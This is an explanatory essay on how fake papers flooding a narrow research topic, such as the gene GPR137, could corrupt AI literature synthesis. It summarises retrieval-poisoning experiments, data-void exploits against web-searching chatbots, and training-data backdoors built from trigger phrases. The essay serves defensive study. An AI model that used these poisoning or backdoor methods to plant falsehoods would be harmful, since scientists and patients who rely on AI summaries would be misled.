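# Flooding narrow research topics with fake papers, and what it does to AI literature synthesis

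## The question, and how AI systems read a research literature

Literature synthesis means finding, reading and combining many studies to answer a research question. Scientists increasingly give this work to AI systems, whose results can only be as good as the papers they find. Fake papers are a problem for any such system, but they may do more harm on a narrow topic (one with few genuine papers) than the same number would in a large field.

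Few people study the human gene GPR137. In *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, Park, West and colleagues (2022) found that it appears in fewer papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, than the median human gene, which appears in 31. They also checked eleven papers on the effects of reducing the gene's product in cancer cells, and seven misidentified DNA or RNA sequences used in the experiments. A scientist who asks an AI assistant what GPR137 does will get an answer that draws on this small literature.

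A wrong sequence can be an honest mistake, so the seven papers are unreliable but not necessarily fraudulent. Seven is still a lot for a literature this small.

### How many scientists ask

Many scientists put such questions to an AI, though estimates of how many vary widely. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day, for any purpose, including coding. The press release on *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers* (2025) gives figures for reading as well as overall use. It reports that 58% of respondents used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, and that 61% used them to find and summarise new research and 51% for literature reviews. The 61% is presumably a share of the AI users, since it exceeds the 58%, and would be about a third of all respondents. *AI Adoption Jumps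 to 84% Among Researchers* (Digital Scholarship, 2025) reports that Wiley's survey of the same year put overall use at 84%. Differences in wording and in who chose to answer probably explain much of the gap.

In *AI for content discovery and submission decisions* (2025), 23% of researchers named AI tools as a way they find content, while 65% named specialist search engines such as Google Scholar. In a larger survey of 11,500 researchers by the company Kudos, one in ten started their search in an AI tool and another 25% started in general search engines, which now often put an AI-written answer above the results. Research Information's *AI now mediates a third of scholarly information discovery, study finds* reports that 40% of the researchers believed that people write or curate those answers, so some scientists read AI syntheses without knowing it.

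Usage logs differ on how scientists use AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Reading and learning alone made up 28%, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. These scientists had signed up for the plan, so they are keener on AI than most scientists. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions with the company's own model, Claude. Data analysis stood out in those sessions, at 33.7% of the total, according to the EconoTimes summary, *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

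In Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), a survey of 10,480 researchers, general-purpose models accounted for 75.9% of all the AI tools respondents named. Most scientists who read with AI are using a chatbot, which can answer from a search, from its training data, or from both.

### From paper to answer

The search route is easiest to follow in a system with a published design. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one that answers scientific questions from a collection of 45 million open-access papers. Commercial assistants differ in detail, and their makers publish less, but the order of steps is much the same.

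The first stage is publication, when a journal accepts a false paper or a preprint server posts it. Editors and referees are the first people who could stop it, but they are poorly placed to do so. Nobody can tell which gene a string of genetic letters targets just by looking at it, and Park and colleagues needed software and hand-checking to find 712 papers with wrong sequences, published in 78 journals. After publication the remedy is retraction, a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. Retraction is rare and slow, and journals had retracted 11 of the 712. One gene paper from 2016, by Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *[Retracted] Upregulation of microRNA‑375 increases the cisplatin‑sensitivity of human gastric cancer cells*, was not retracted until January 2025. The journal withdrew it because a reader had noticed what looked like overlapping pieces of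 the same image presented as different experiments.

The next step is indexing. OpenScholar's builders split each paper into 250-word passages, added the paper's title to each one, and converted all 234 million passages into lists of numbers that are close together when the passages have similar meanings. False papers are indexed along with the rest. The index's maintainers can remove retracted papers, but only if the retraction notice arrives in time. OpenScholar's collection runs to October 2024, so a copy of the Zhou paper in it would carry no warning. Other programs extract single facts from papers and store them in databases. A database of facts that link two things, such as a drug and the disease it treats, is called a knowledge graph. Park and colleagues searched five gene databases that rely on this kind of text mining for their set of problem papers, and found some in all five, with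 as many as 207 in one. Curators could catch the errors in these databases if they went back to the papers.

To search, OpenScholar converts the question into numbers as well and fetches the 100 nearest passages. It adds the ten most-cited papers for each of several keywords and ten results from a web search restricted to academic sites. A second model, the reranker, processes each passage together with the question and scores its relevance. The system adjusts the scores for citation counts, allows at most three passages from any one paper, and sends the best-scoring passages to the language model. These passages are called the top-k, meaning the k highest-ranked, and the answer is based only on them unless the system searches again.

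A false paper gets through this step by being on topic, which is easy. Most of the single-gene papers that Park and colleagues collected name one gene in the title, and OpenScholar repeats the title on every passage. The designers of the ranking could stop such papers, but relevance scores do not measure truth. Citation count, the one ingredient that tracks reputation, is weak protection because false papers get cited too. Other authors had cited the 712 problem papers 17,183 times by March 2021, an average of about 24 times each. The limit of three passages per paper keeps one long paper from crowding out the rest, but it does not stop ten short papers from doing so.

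The language model then drafts an answer from the passages, writes up to three comments on its draft, searches again if more material is needed to address a comment, revises the draft, and finally checks that each claim needing support has a citation. This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection and a language model answers from the results.

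RAG does fix the problem of invented citations. Without retrieval, GPT-4o invented between 78% and 90% of its citations in tests by Asai and colleagues, while OpenScholar, which uses retrieval, cited about as accurately as human experts. The usual safeguards target the same problem. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* recommends restricting the model to the retrieved documents and verifying its citations. Both measures rely on the documents being sound. A fabricated paper in the index passes a citation check because the paper exists and contains the cited claim.

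To stop a fake paper at this stage, the model would have to judge the study itself. Researchers interviewed by the magazine The Scientist for *Early verdicts on Claude Science* thought Anthropic's research tool needed work in this area. Human reviewers weigh how good each paper is as well as how many papers agree. One interviewee, Lecoq, could get the AI to weigh quality to some extent by telling it to. A batch of matching fakes would fool a system that mostly counts agreement.

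The scientist reading the answer is the last person who might catch the error. Scientists in the study by Liao and colleagues asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. But a scientist who clicks on the citation will find the false paper, which supports the answer. *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that over half the users of the institute's report-writing tool go back to old reports. Those reports do not change when a journal later retracts one of their sources.

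### The path through training

Papers can also affect an AI system's answer without a search, because language models learn from enormous collections of text that include research papers and can repeat findings from them. The same collection of papers can be used for both training and search. The OpenScholar team further trained its search model on the same papers that it searches, then used their abstracts to generate practice questions and answers for a smaller language model.

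A false claim that a model learns in training is harder to remove. The model's answer may not include a citation, so the reader may have no source to check. A retraction notice doesn't remove the claim from a finished model, though a later search may find the notice. Developers have the best chance of keeping the claim out if they filter the text before training, but that means checking millions of documents, including on topics they don't know well.

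Security researchers use the term data poisoning for planting false material where an AI system will learn from it or retrieve it. The term implies intent, but much of the false material in the literature got there for other reasons.

### Who writes false papers, and why

Many fake papers are produced for money. A paper mill is a business that mass-produces fraudulent or formulaic papers and sells authorship to people who need publications. Its customers want a line on a CV and hardly care whether anyone believes the result. Mills leave traces because they reuse material. Park and colleagues found one supposedly inert control sequence, which in fact targets a gene, in 31 of 75 problem papers. They suspect mills in such cases but do not claim proof. In a retraction notice for a bladder cancer paper, Fisher (2021) reports that the paper's raw data closely resembled the data behind several other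 papers, all with different authors.

Authors can produce worthless papers without intending fraud, by letting a model draft the text, references or analysis and not checking the output. Codreanu and colleagues list as a current worry that AI will speed up research that merely looks scientific, though they give no count. It is no longer hard to make a paper look scientific. In a summary of their article on "poisoned literature", researchers at the University of Cambridge cite a manuscript that an automated system produced, from hypothesis to figures, and that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference.

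Someone might also publish fake papers deliberately to mislead readers or machines. A company might want its drug to look better, or a government might want a line of research to look hopeless. Neither Park and colleagues nor the Cambridge group describes a campaign aimed at AI synthesis of a scientific niche. The invented disease bixonimania did fool AI assistants, but it was a researchers' test. The threat has therefore been demonstrated, though the evidence here so far includes no real attack. Legitimate publishers already have an incentive to write for machines. The Kudos study advises them to prepare "answer-ready" content so that AI tools will pick up their papers, and a dishonest author can follow the same advice.

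Concentrated flooding is the addition of many fake or worthless papers or datasets on one narrow topic. It can happen by design or because a paper mill found a template that sold. The motive makes little difference to the AI system reading the papers, but it matters more for defence. A mill repeats itself and leaves patterns that software can find, whereas someone who wants a particular false claim believed has reason to vary the papers.

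### The hypothesis

The claim to test is that an AI system is more likely to answer wrongly about a narrow topic than a large one when both contain the same number of fake papers.

If someone adds f fake papers to a topic with g genuine ones, the contamination share is f/(f+g). Ten fakes make up a third of the literature on a topic with twenty genuine papers, but only about half a percent on a topic with two thousand. If errors rise with this share, the same number of fakes does more harm to the narrow topic, and the hypothesis holds almost by arithmetic. If errors depend only on f, the size of the topic doesn't matter and the hypothesis fails.

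A fair test would take topics of different sizes, add the same number of comparable fake papers to each, ask the same system the same questions before and after, and count how often its answers adopt the false claim. The answers from before are an essential baseline because the system has little to work with on obscure topics and may answer poorly even without the fakes. A tester with no baseline would blame the fakes for those poor answers.

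This question is separate from whether narrow topics attract more fakes and whether errors last longer on them. A topic could be very easy to corrupt and still attract few fakes, or attract many that are quickly cleared. Narrow topics may not attract more fakes. In the survey by Park and colleagues, the genes at the centre of the problem papers had a median of 167 papers each, compared with 31 for human genes generally, and GPR137 was one of only two repeatedly affected genes below the general median. It seems plausible that errors last longer on narrow topics, because fewer people read the papers and could complain, but that is a guess about readers and needs its own evidence.

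Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the question. Theory gives the prediction and the conditions under which it fails. Experiments that plant falsehoods in training data can separate the effect of their share from the effect of their number, because the experimenter controls both. Experiments with search indexes and knowledge graphs can do the same for retrieval. Trials that give AI agents falsified data show whether a system that runs whole studies detects the problem. Tests of public assistants involve products that scientists use, but the tester can't see or control the text those products draw on. Surveys of fraudulent papers show where fakes appear, and retraction records show how long they stay in the literature. Recalculated meta-analyses (statistical poolings of many studies, run again without the bad ones) show how much the fakes had changed the conclusion. Only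 an experiment that varies the size of the topic while holding the number of fakes fixed tests the hypothesis directly.

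## Why a small topic might be easier to corrupt: the arithmetic and its limits

The simplest argument for the hypothesis is that a fixed number of fakes makes up a larger share of a smaller topic. With f fake papers and g genuine ones, the contamination share is f/(f+g). Ten fakes are one third of the papers on a topic with 20 genuine papers, but only about one in 2,000 on a topic with 20,000.

Suppose a search step picked ten papers on the topic at random and passed them to a language model. On the small topic, the ten would include 3.3 fakes on average, and more than 99% of searches would return at least one. On the large topic, the average would be 0.005, so about one search in 200 would return a fake. Even on the small topic, the fakes would outnumber the genuine papers in only about 4% of searches. That would protect a system that follows the majority, but not one that averages what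 it reads.

### Search does not pick at random

Real search systems rank papers by how well they match the question. If all ten fakes match better than every genuine paper, they take all ten places on both the small topic and the large one. The large topic's extra 19,980 genuine papers make no difference, because the model never receives them.

Most cases fall between these extremes, where the result depends on how many genuine papers outrank the fakes. If three do, the fakes take the other seven places in the top ten, and if ten or more do, the fakes get none. A larger topic is safer only because it is likely to contain more papers that outrank the fakes. Suppose each genuine paper has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. A topic with 20 genuine papers will almost never contain one that does, but a topic with 20,000 will contain about twenty, enough to push the fakes out of the top ten.

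| How the search fills ten places | Average fakes, 20 genuine papers | Average fakes, 20,000 genuine papers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 | 0.005 |
| Every fake outranks every genuine paper | 10 | 10 |
| One genuine paper in 1,000 outranks the fakes | almost 10 | about 0.01 |

An experiment by Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, shows how misleading the overall share of fakes can be. They added five fakes for one question at a time to SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts with 300 test questions. Each fake repeated the wording of the question. The five made up 0.10% of the collection, so a random draw of ten would contain 0.01 of them on average. All or nearly all five reached the top ten results under each of three ranking methods. The team then added five fakes for every question at once,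 which raised the share more than two hundredfold, to 22%. With ordinary keyword ranking, the average number of fakes in the top ten rose only from 5.0 to 6.2.

The same thing happens in much bigger collections. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), planting five texts per question among nearly 2.7 million clean ones produced the planted answer 97% of the time.

The fakes in both experiments targeted questions that the experimenters knew in advance, but a paper mill doesn't know what people will ask. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested fakes on the questions they targeted and also on unforeseen questions about the same topic. The search always returned at least one fake for the targeted questions. For the unforeseen ones, it did so 90.8% of the time in a collection of 10,000 documents, but only 9.6% of the time in a collection of 100,000. Chen and colleagues attribute the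 fall mainly to competition from genuine documents. Some of it may come from the fast, approximate search that large collections need, which can miss a fake altogether. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the experiment doesn't quite test it, because Chen and colleagues enlarged the whole collection rather than one topic.

Size therefore protects a topic when the fakes match the question only loosely, but they do not have to match it very closely to get through. In another test by Sung and colleagues, on questions with at least eight informative words, fakes containing just two of those words reached the top ten for 39.5% of questions, and fakes containing four did so for 89.5%. This probably makes narrow topics easier targets, since people can ask only a limited range of questions about a little-studied gene, and almost every question will include its name.

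A topic's size depends on how many papers address a particular question, so a large field can contain many small topics. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) lists real requests from users of such tools, including one for a literature review on artificial intelligence in management accounting and another for papers to prove that the protein BAK sits mainly on the outer membrane of mitochondria. BAK helps to control cell death, which has an enormous literature, but most of those papers don't address where BAK sits. Ten fake papers about its location would compete only with the real papers that do.

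### Reading more papers, and pooling them

One remedy is to read further down the ranked list. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a case with 5 fakes where retrieving 20 documents instead of 10 raises the number of genuine ones from 5 to 15. The extra documents may dilute or override the fakes. On a large topic, a system can keep reading further for a long time. On a topic with 20 genuine papers and 10 fakes, it runs out after 30, and a third of what it has read is still fake, regardless of how the papers were ranked.

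The share of fake trials matters most directly when someone pools results in a meta-analysis. Suppose five genuine trials find that a treatment has no effect, and two fake trials report an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large. With equal weights, the average is (2 × 0.8 + 5 × 0)/7, or 0.23. With fifty genuine trials instead of five, it is 1.6/52, or 0.03. In both cases, the error is the share of fake trials multiplied by the gap between the fake result and the true one. If every trial has fifty patients in each group, only the average of 0.23 passes the usual test of statistical significance, so the fakes would make a useless treatment look effective on the small topic but not on the large one.

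Real meta-analyses usually give more weight to larger trials, which weakens the protection that fifty genuine trials provide, because a fabricator can invent any number of patients. If each of the two fakes reports ten times as many patients as a genuine trial, and weight is proportional to size, the average across all 52 trials is back at 0.23. Researchers have measured how much retracted trials shift the results of published meta-analyses.

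This arithmetic may not apply to training, where some experiments have found that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to corrupt a model, regardless of how much clean text is in the training data.

### When five papers count as one

When an AI system writes a summary, the number of papers that agree is more likely to influence it than an average, which it seldom calculates. That agreement is weaker evidence if the papers aren't independent.

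Suppose a paper favours a claim 3 to 1, meaning the paper is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Five independent papers of this kind together favour the claim by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243 to 1. A reader who began with odds of 10 to 1 against the claim should end with odds of about 24 to 1 in its favour. But if all five papers come from one source, such as a mill that reused one dataset, together they favour the claim only 3 to 1, and the same reader should still think it is probably false.

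Papers can also be partly dependent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for sources with normally distributed errors, in which k sources whose errors have correlation ρ are worth k/[1+(k−1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five papers are worth 1.7 independent papers, and the odds come to about 6 to 1. Further papers add very little, because the total can never exceed two. Flooding is therefore mostly a danger to readers who assume the papers are independent, since a reader who knew the correlation would be hard to mislead this way.

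If each genuine paper favours the opposite conclusion 3 to 1, a reader who treats every paper as independent will reach the false conclusion when the fakes are in the majority. Five fakes against two genuine papers leave odds of 27 to 1 for the false claim. Ten fakes against 20 genuine papers would not change this reader's mind, although they would move an average by a third of the gap between the genuine and fake results. A small topic is still easier to corrupt, because a handful of fakes is enough for a majority, but fewer than that may do no visible damage.

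Some language models treat copies as confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models false claims about invented people, along with made-up news reports supporting the claims. Phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical copies from different outlets. It accepted only 50% after ten copies, so it was not simply multiplying odds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76% with three copies, which could be chance, and accepted none of the claims when a note explained that the copies came from one source. With three differently worded reports and no note, it accepted all of them. Papers from a mill are more like this last case, since they have different authors, at least some different text, and no note explaining that they share a source.

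Metales and colleagues also tested falsehoods that contradicted well-known facts. After three copies, phi4 accepted 24% of these, compared with 90% of the falsehoods about invented people. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 16% and 76%. A model's prior knowledge seems to counteract false reports much as genuine papers do. On an obscure topic, the model has less prior knowledge and fewer genuine papers to counteract a fake one. However, the test used short news claims, and models might respond differently to scientific findings.

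Newer models can do much better when they are given information about how the sources are related. When Shao and colleagues told each model exactly how strongly the reports depended on one another, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three reports that only repeated one source the weight of 2.9 independent reports, when the correct weight was one.

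Models also differ in how much weight they give to independence when other information competes with it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) asked 13 models to choose between conflicting accounts and varied whether the supporting reports were independent. This shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol relied heavily on the sources' track records instead. In both studies the prompts described where the reports came from, but journals do not label papers that came from the same mill, so a model reading the literature has to infer the connection.

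Asking several AI systems may not help either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents which share a search collection may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. Three assistants that all retrieve the same GPR137 papers are a weak check on one another. A scientist who compares their answers may miss this problem. Psychologists and economists have found that people often treat overlapping sources as independent, an error called correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several of their studies.

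### Data voids

Thin coverage was a known weakness of web search before AI assistants existed. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, used the term data void for a search term with little relevant material, none at all, or only bad material. One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Hardly anyone searched for the name, and the first page of results consisted mostly of pages that websites generate automatically for every town. Golebiewski and boyd judged that someone could fairly easily get a new page onto that first page. This matters because users went on to the second page in fewer than 3% of searches on Microsoft's Bing. A model that answers from the top ten passages is similarly limited to the first results, unless it searches again.

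Some voids become important suddenly. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small place in Texas, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. While there was little else to find, people with a political agenda spread the false claim that he belonged to the left-wing movement Antifa. Within hours they had influenced the front page of search results, and a *Newsweek* headline repeated the claim. Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages is not enough, because new ones can fill the gap if nobody has written anything good. Retracting a fake paper has the same limit, because it leaves the topic with as few real papers as before.

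The idea does carry over to chatbots that search the web. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) made up 56 harmless falsehoods, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted pages appeared in 31% of 504 answers, and only about a quarter of the answers that used the planted content included a warning. But a manipulator can exploit a void only if the search engine can find the page. Pages on a site more than six years old appeared in 56% of answers, while pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine appeared in none.

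Scholarly search removes much of that obstacle because it indexes fake papers along with genuine ones. Whoever writes a fake still has to get it into a journal or onto a preprint server, and journals check more than web hosts do. Citation counts also favour older papers, whereas web search tends to favour fresh pages. But this handicap is small on a narrow topic, where the genuine papers may have few citations themselves.

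Voids can also come from wording. Guerra and colleagues built some of theirs around newly coined terms, outdated terms, and unusual names for familiar ideas. In science, the name of an invented disease such as bixonimania is a coined term, and a gene's former name is an outdated one. Search by meaning should close some of these gaps, because it can match a passage to a question that uses different words. But it always returns the closest passages, however poorly they match, and the model may build an answer from them. A web search for a random string of letters usually finds nothing, so the user can at least see that nothing matched.

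Guerra and colleagues did not test well-covered topics. They point out that success varied a lot between voids, so a fair comparison would have to keep the topic as constant as possible. They also note that planting falsehoods about a subject like vaccine efficacy would raise ethical problems. Their result shows that voids are easy to exploit, but not how much easier they are than well-covered topics.

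### What protects a small field

Fake papers can be easier to spot in a small field. A specialist in a field of thirty papers may have read them all and know every laboratory that could have done the experiments, so an unfamiliar group with a surprising result will stand out. Nobody can know a field of 20,000 papers this well.

A sudden burst of papers is also easier to see on a small topic. If a topic gets two papers in an average year and they arrive at random, a year with ten or more should happen by chance about once in 20,000 years. On a topic with 2,000 papers a year, the total normally varies by about 45 in either direction, so ten extra papers would not stand out. A burst is a good reason to check for fraud, but it isn't proof, since a real discovery or a new public dataset can also cause one.

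Both advantages depend on someone paying attention. Some small fields have an active community, but many human genes are probably closer to topics that nobody works on. Park and colleagues found the errors in the GPR137 papers through a systematic check, after publication. Even when specialists spot a fake, their finding won't reach an AI system unless they get a correction or retraction into the record. People who ask an AI about a narrow topic are often not specialists, since specialists have less need to ask.

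### The chance of error and the total harm

Fewer people ask about small topics, which limits the total harm but doesn't change the chance that any one answer is wrong. The total harm is roughly the number of questions, times the added chance of a wrong answer, times the harm from each wrong answer, times the chance that nobody corrects it in time.

If a batch of fake papers adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a wrong answer on a topic that gets 50 questions a year, it causes 15 extra wrong answers a year. If the same batch adds only 0.1 points on a topic that gets 100,000 questions a year, it causes 100. The added risk per question is 300 times higher on the small topic, but the fakes do more total harm on the large one, provided that the errors are equally serious and equally likely to last.

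A doctor with a question about a rare disease may find only a few papers and have no colleague who knows the subject. A wrong answer could affect treatment, and the doctor would have little to check it against. On a large topic, a wrong answer is more likely to contradict something the reader already knows or will soon come across.

The number of questions can also change quickly. The summary of the longer 2019 version of *Data voids* notes that most voids can be harmless until something prompts many people to search for the same term. In science, this could be an outbreak of a little-known virus or a drug company's announcement about an obscure gene. Rare searches also add up. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that Google showed warnings about low-quality results on 0.02% of sampled searches. Up to fifty times as many result pages met the study's own criteria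 for data voids, which would be as much as 1% of the sample, even though hardly anyone makes any one of these searches.

Software also searches the literature on obscure genes. A program that fills a gene database from published papers processes GPR137 in the same way as the most famous cancer gene. A program that ranks thousands of genes as possible drug targets searches the literature on each of them. If it favours little-studied targets, a false result about an obscure gene could put that gene near the top of the list.

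## Experiments that put false claims into training data

False papers can also reach a model through its training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, found that 250 documents could corrupt both a small model and one about 20 times larger. It reported that diluting a fixed number of fakes in a larger training collection gave almost no protection.

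### A fixed number of documents

The team trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns). Each model generally trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

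Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to train the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. The team counted the attack as a success if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for a model with 13 billion.

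Souly and colleagues then varied the poisoned share. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, poisoning between 0.1% and 5% of the examples to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Versions that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned ones worked.

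Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The rate depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they tried only three mixtures, too few to establish a general pattern. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the instruction and safety training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

### Why a trigger differs from a disputed fact

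Only the number of fakes seems to matter in this experiment, not their share of the whole training collection. But most of that collection has nothing to do with the trigger, so the result does not necessarily count against the hypothesis.

A trigger is a phrase that ordinary text almost never contains, so nearly every document that includes it is poisoned. If we treat the trigger as a topic, it has 250 fake documents and no genuine ones, a contamination share of 100%. Adding billions of tokens about other subjects doesn't change that share. The result is therefore compatible with the hypothesis, as long as a model also needs some minimum number of documents to learn anything.

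When a false claim is about a disputed scientific fact, genuine papers in the training data contradict it. A language model learns to predict the next word, and with enough training its predictions roughly reflect how often each continuation appeared in similar text. If 250 documents say that a protein promotes tumour growth and 5,000 equally long ones say that it suppresses growth, less than 5% of the relevant text supports the false claim. Souly and colleagues didn't test such a conflict, so their result can't show whether genuine documents would have reduced the effect of the planted ones.

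The result applies most directly to claims that nobody has contradicted, such as the existence of an invented disease. The little-studied gene GPR137 comes close to this case, but 250 fakes would be at least eight times the number of existing papers on it. A plausible claim about a gene might also need more or fewer documents than gibberish does, and the team lists how much data other behaviours require as an open question.

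### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular training collection where false medical claims have to compete with a large amount of medical research. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost five dollars to generate, increased harmful content by 4.8%.

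That is a modest effect for 2,000 articles, given that 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Genuine writing about vaccines may have counteracted much of the misinformation, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure, including how they measured success.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard question sets for evaluating medical models, so these tests did not reveal the damage. The tests cover medicine broadly, so errors on a few subjects hardly affect the score, and an error about one gene would probably not affect it at all. In 2021, Matthew Jagielski and colleagues described the same problem in older systems, where attacks made a classifier fail on a chosen subgroup of cases while its overall accuracy stayed high.

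The experiment could also have shown whether rarer concepts are easier to corrupt. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* lists how often The Pile mentions each concept. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common, while the names of specific medications are among the rarest. When the team attacked several medical fields, it generated 5,000 false articles for each targeted term, regardless of how common the term was. Comparing the harm across those terms would therefore come close to a direct test of the hypothesis.

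However, the supplement doesn't report harm by frequency. The reviewers read hundreds of passages, which may be too few to compare individual concepts. Most of the concepts were probably not narrow, since the 60 topics in the study averaged well over 200,000 mentions each, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*.

Kowatek also quotes the team's finding that heavily poisoned models produced more harmful content about concepts nobody had attacked. *PoisonBench* (2024), a set of tests for poisoning in a later stage of training, also found more side effects in a more vulnerable model. This spillover makes it harder to compare topics within a poisoned model, because the untouched topics can be affected too. Testers need a separate model, trained without the fakes, as a baseline.

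Alber and colleagues assumed that misinformation would enter through open web pages. In their supplement, they divide The Pile's sources into "vulnerable" and "stable" groups, and count PubMed's abstracts and full articles as stable because people vet them. That grouping is reasonable for falsehoods posted online, but it doesn't adequately account for paper mills, whose fake papers have already passed a journal's checks. PubMed supplies most of the medical concepts in The Pile, so fake papers there could matter more than fake web pages.

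### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also developed a way to screen a model's answers. GPT-4 extracts simple links from the answer, and a program flags any link that isn't in a knowledge graph as potentially harmful. The method caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and about 80% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

This check would probably work less well on narrow topics. The graph contained 416,302 links among 21,706 concepts, so it is likely to lack many true findings about obscure genes, and the program would flag those findings as errors. The graph could also contain false findings, because its makers extracted the links automatically from PubMed. If a paper mill's claim became one of those links, the program would approve it. Deliberately poisoning a knowledge graph could have the same effect.

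The team tried three simpler remedies on poisoned models. They told a model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and trained a model further on medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful output. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions or use supplied documents well, so the same remedies might work better on a modern assistant.

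### True and false statements about the same fact

In a more controlled experiment, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026, *Layer of Truth*) took four existing models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on text containing competing true and false versions of 52 well-established facts. One was that hockey players hit a puck, and the false version replaced the puck with a ball. The text came in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and academic prose.

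The poisoning ratio is the fraction of new statements about a fact that were false. It is that fact's contamination share within the new text. At a ratio of 50%, half of the new text about the fact was false, but that false text was a tiny fraction of everything the model had ever read.

When 10% of the statements were false, the models chose the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. When 50% were false, they did so 27% to 33% of the time, and when 90% or more were false, over 55% of the time. The abstract gives over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results support that figure only at the top of the range. The models had already learned the true facts in their original training, which may be why they chose the false answer less than half the time when true and false statements were evenly split.

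These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't separate the effect of the share of false statements from the effect of their number. The total amount of new text stayed the same, so raising the share from 10% to 50% also meant five times as many false statements. To separate the two effects, Churina and colleagues would have had to keep the false statements fixed and vary only the true ones.

A model's preference for the true answer often stayed stable for a long time, then flipped to the false one within a short stretch of training. This pattern and the gap between 100 and 250 documents in the backdoor experiment both suggest a threshold. If there is one, a model might be close to changing its answer even when a few fakes have had no visible effect.

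The models' answers shifted further towards the false answer on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, even though the models saw both kinds equally often. This is evidence against the hypothesis. It may be easier to teach a model a familiar wrong word, such as "ball", than a wrong date or technical term. But none of this shows what would happen with a truly obscure subject, because the facts came mainly from general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France and the atomic number of gold.

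### Are false rare facts easier to teach?

Language models are unreliable on rare facts even without poisoning. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the research on why. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. A fact that appears in only a few documents causes few adjustments, and later text about other subjects can undo them. A model can also do well in training by guessing what is typical, so it may predict the usual properties of a cancer-related gene without learning anything specific about GPR137.

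Rare names add to the problem, because a model often splits them into fragments that also occur in unrelated words. Models frequently give fluent but false answers to questions about rare subjects. In one study that Badhe and colleagues cite, open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the signs and symptoms.

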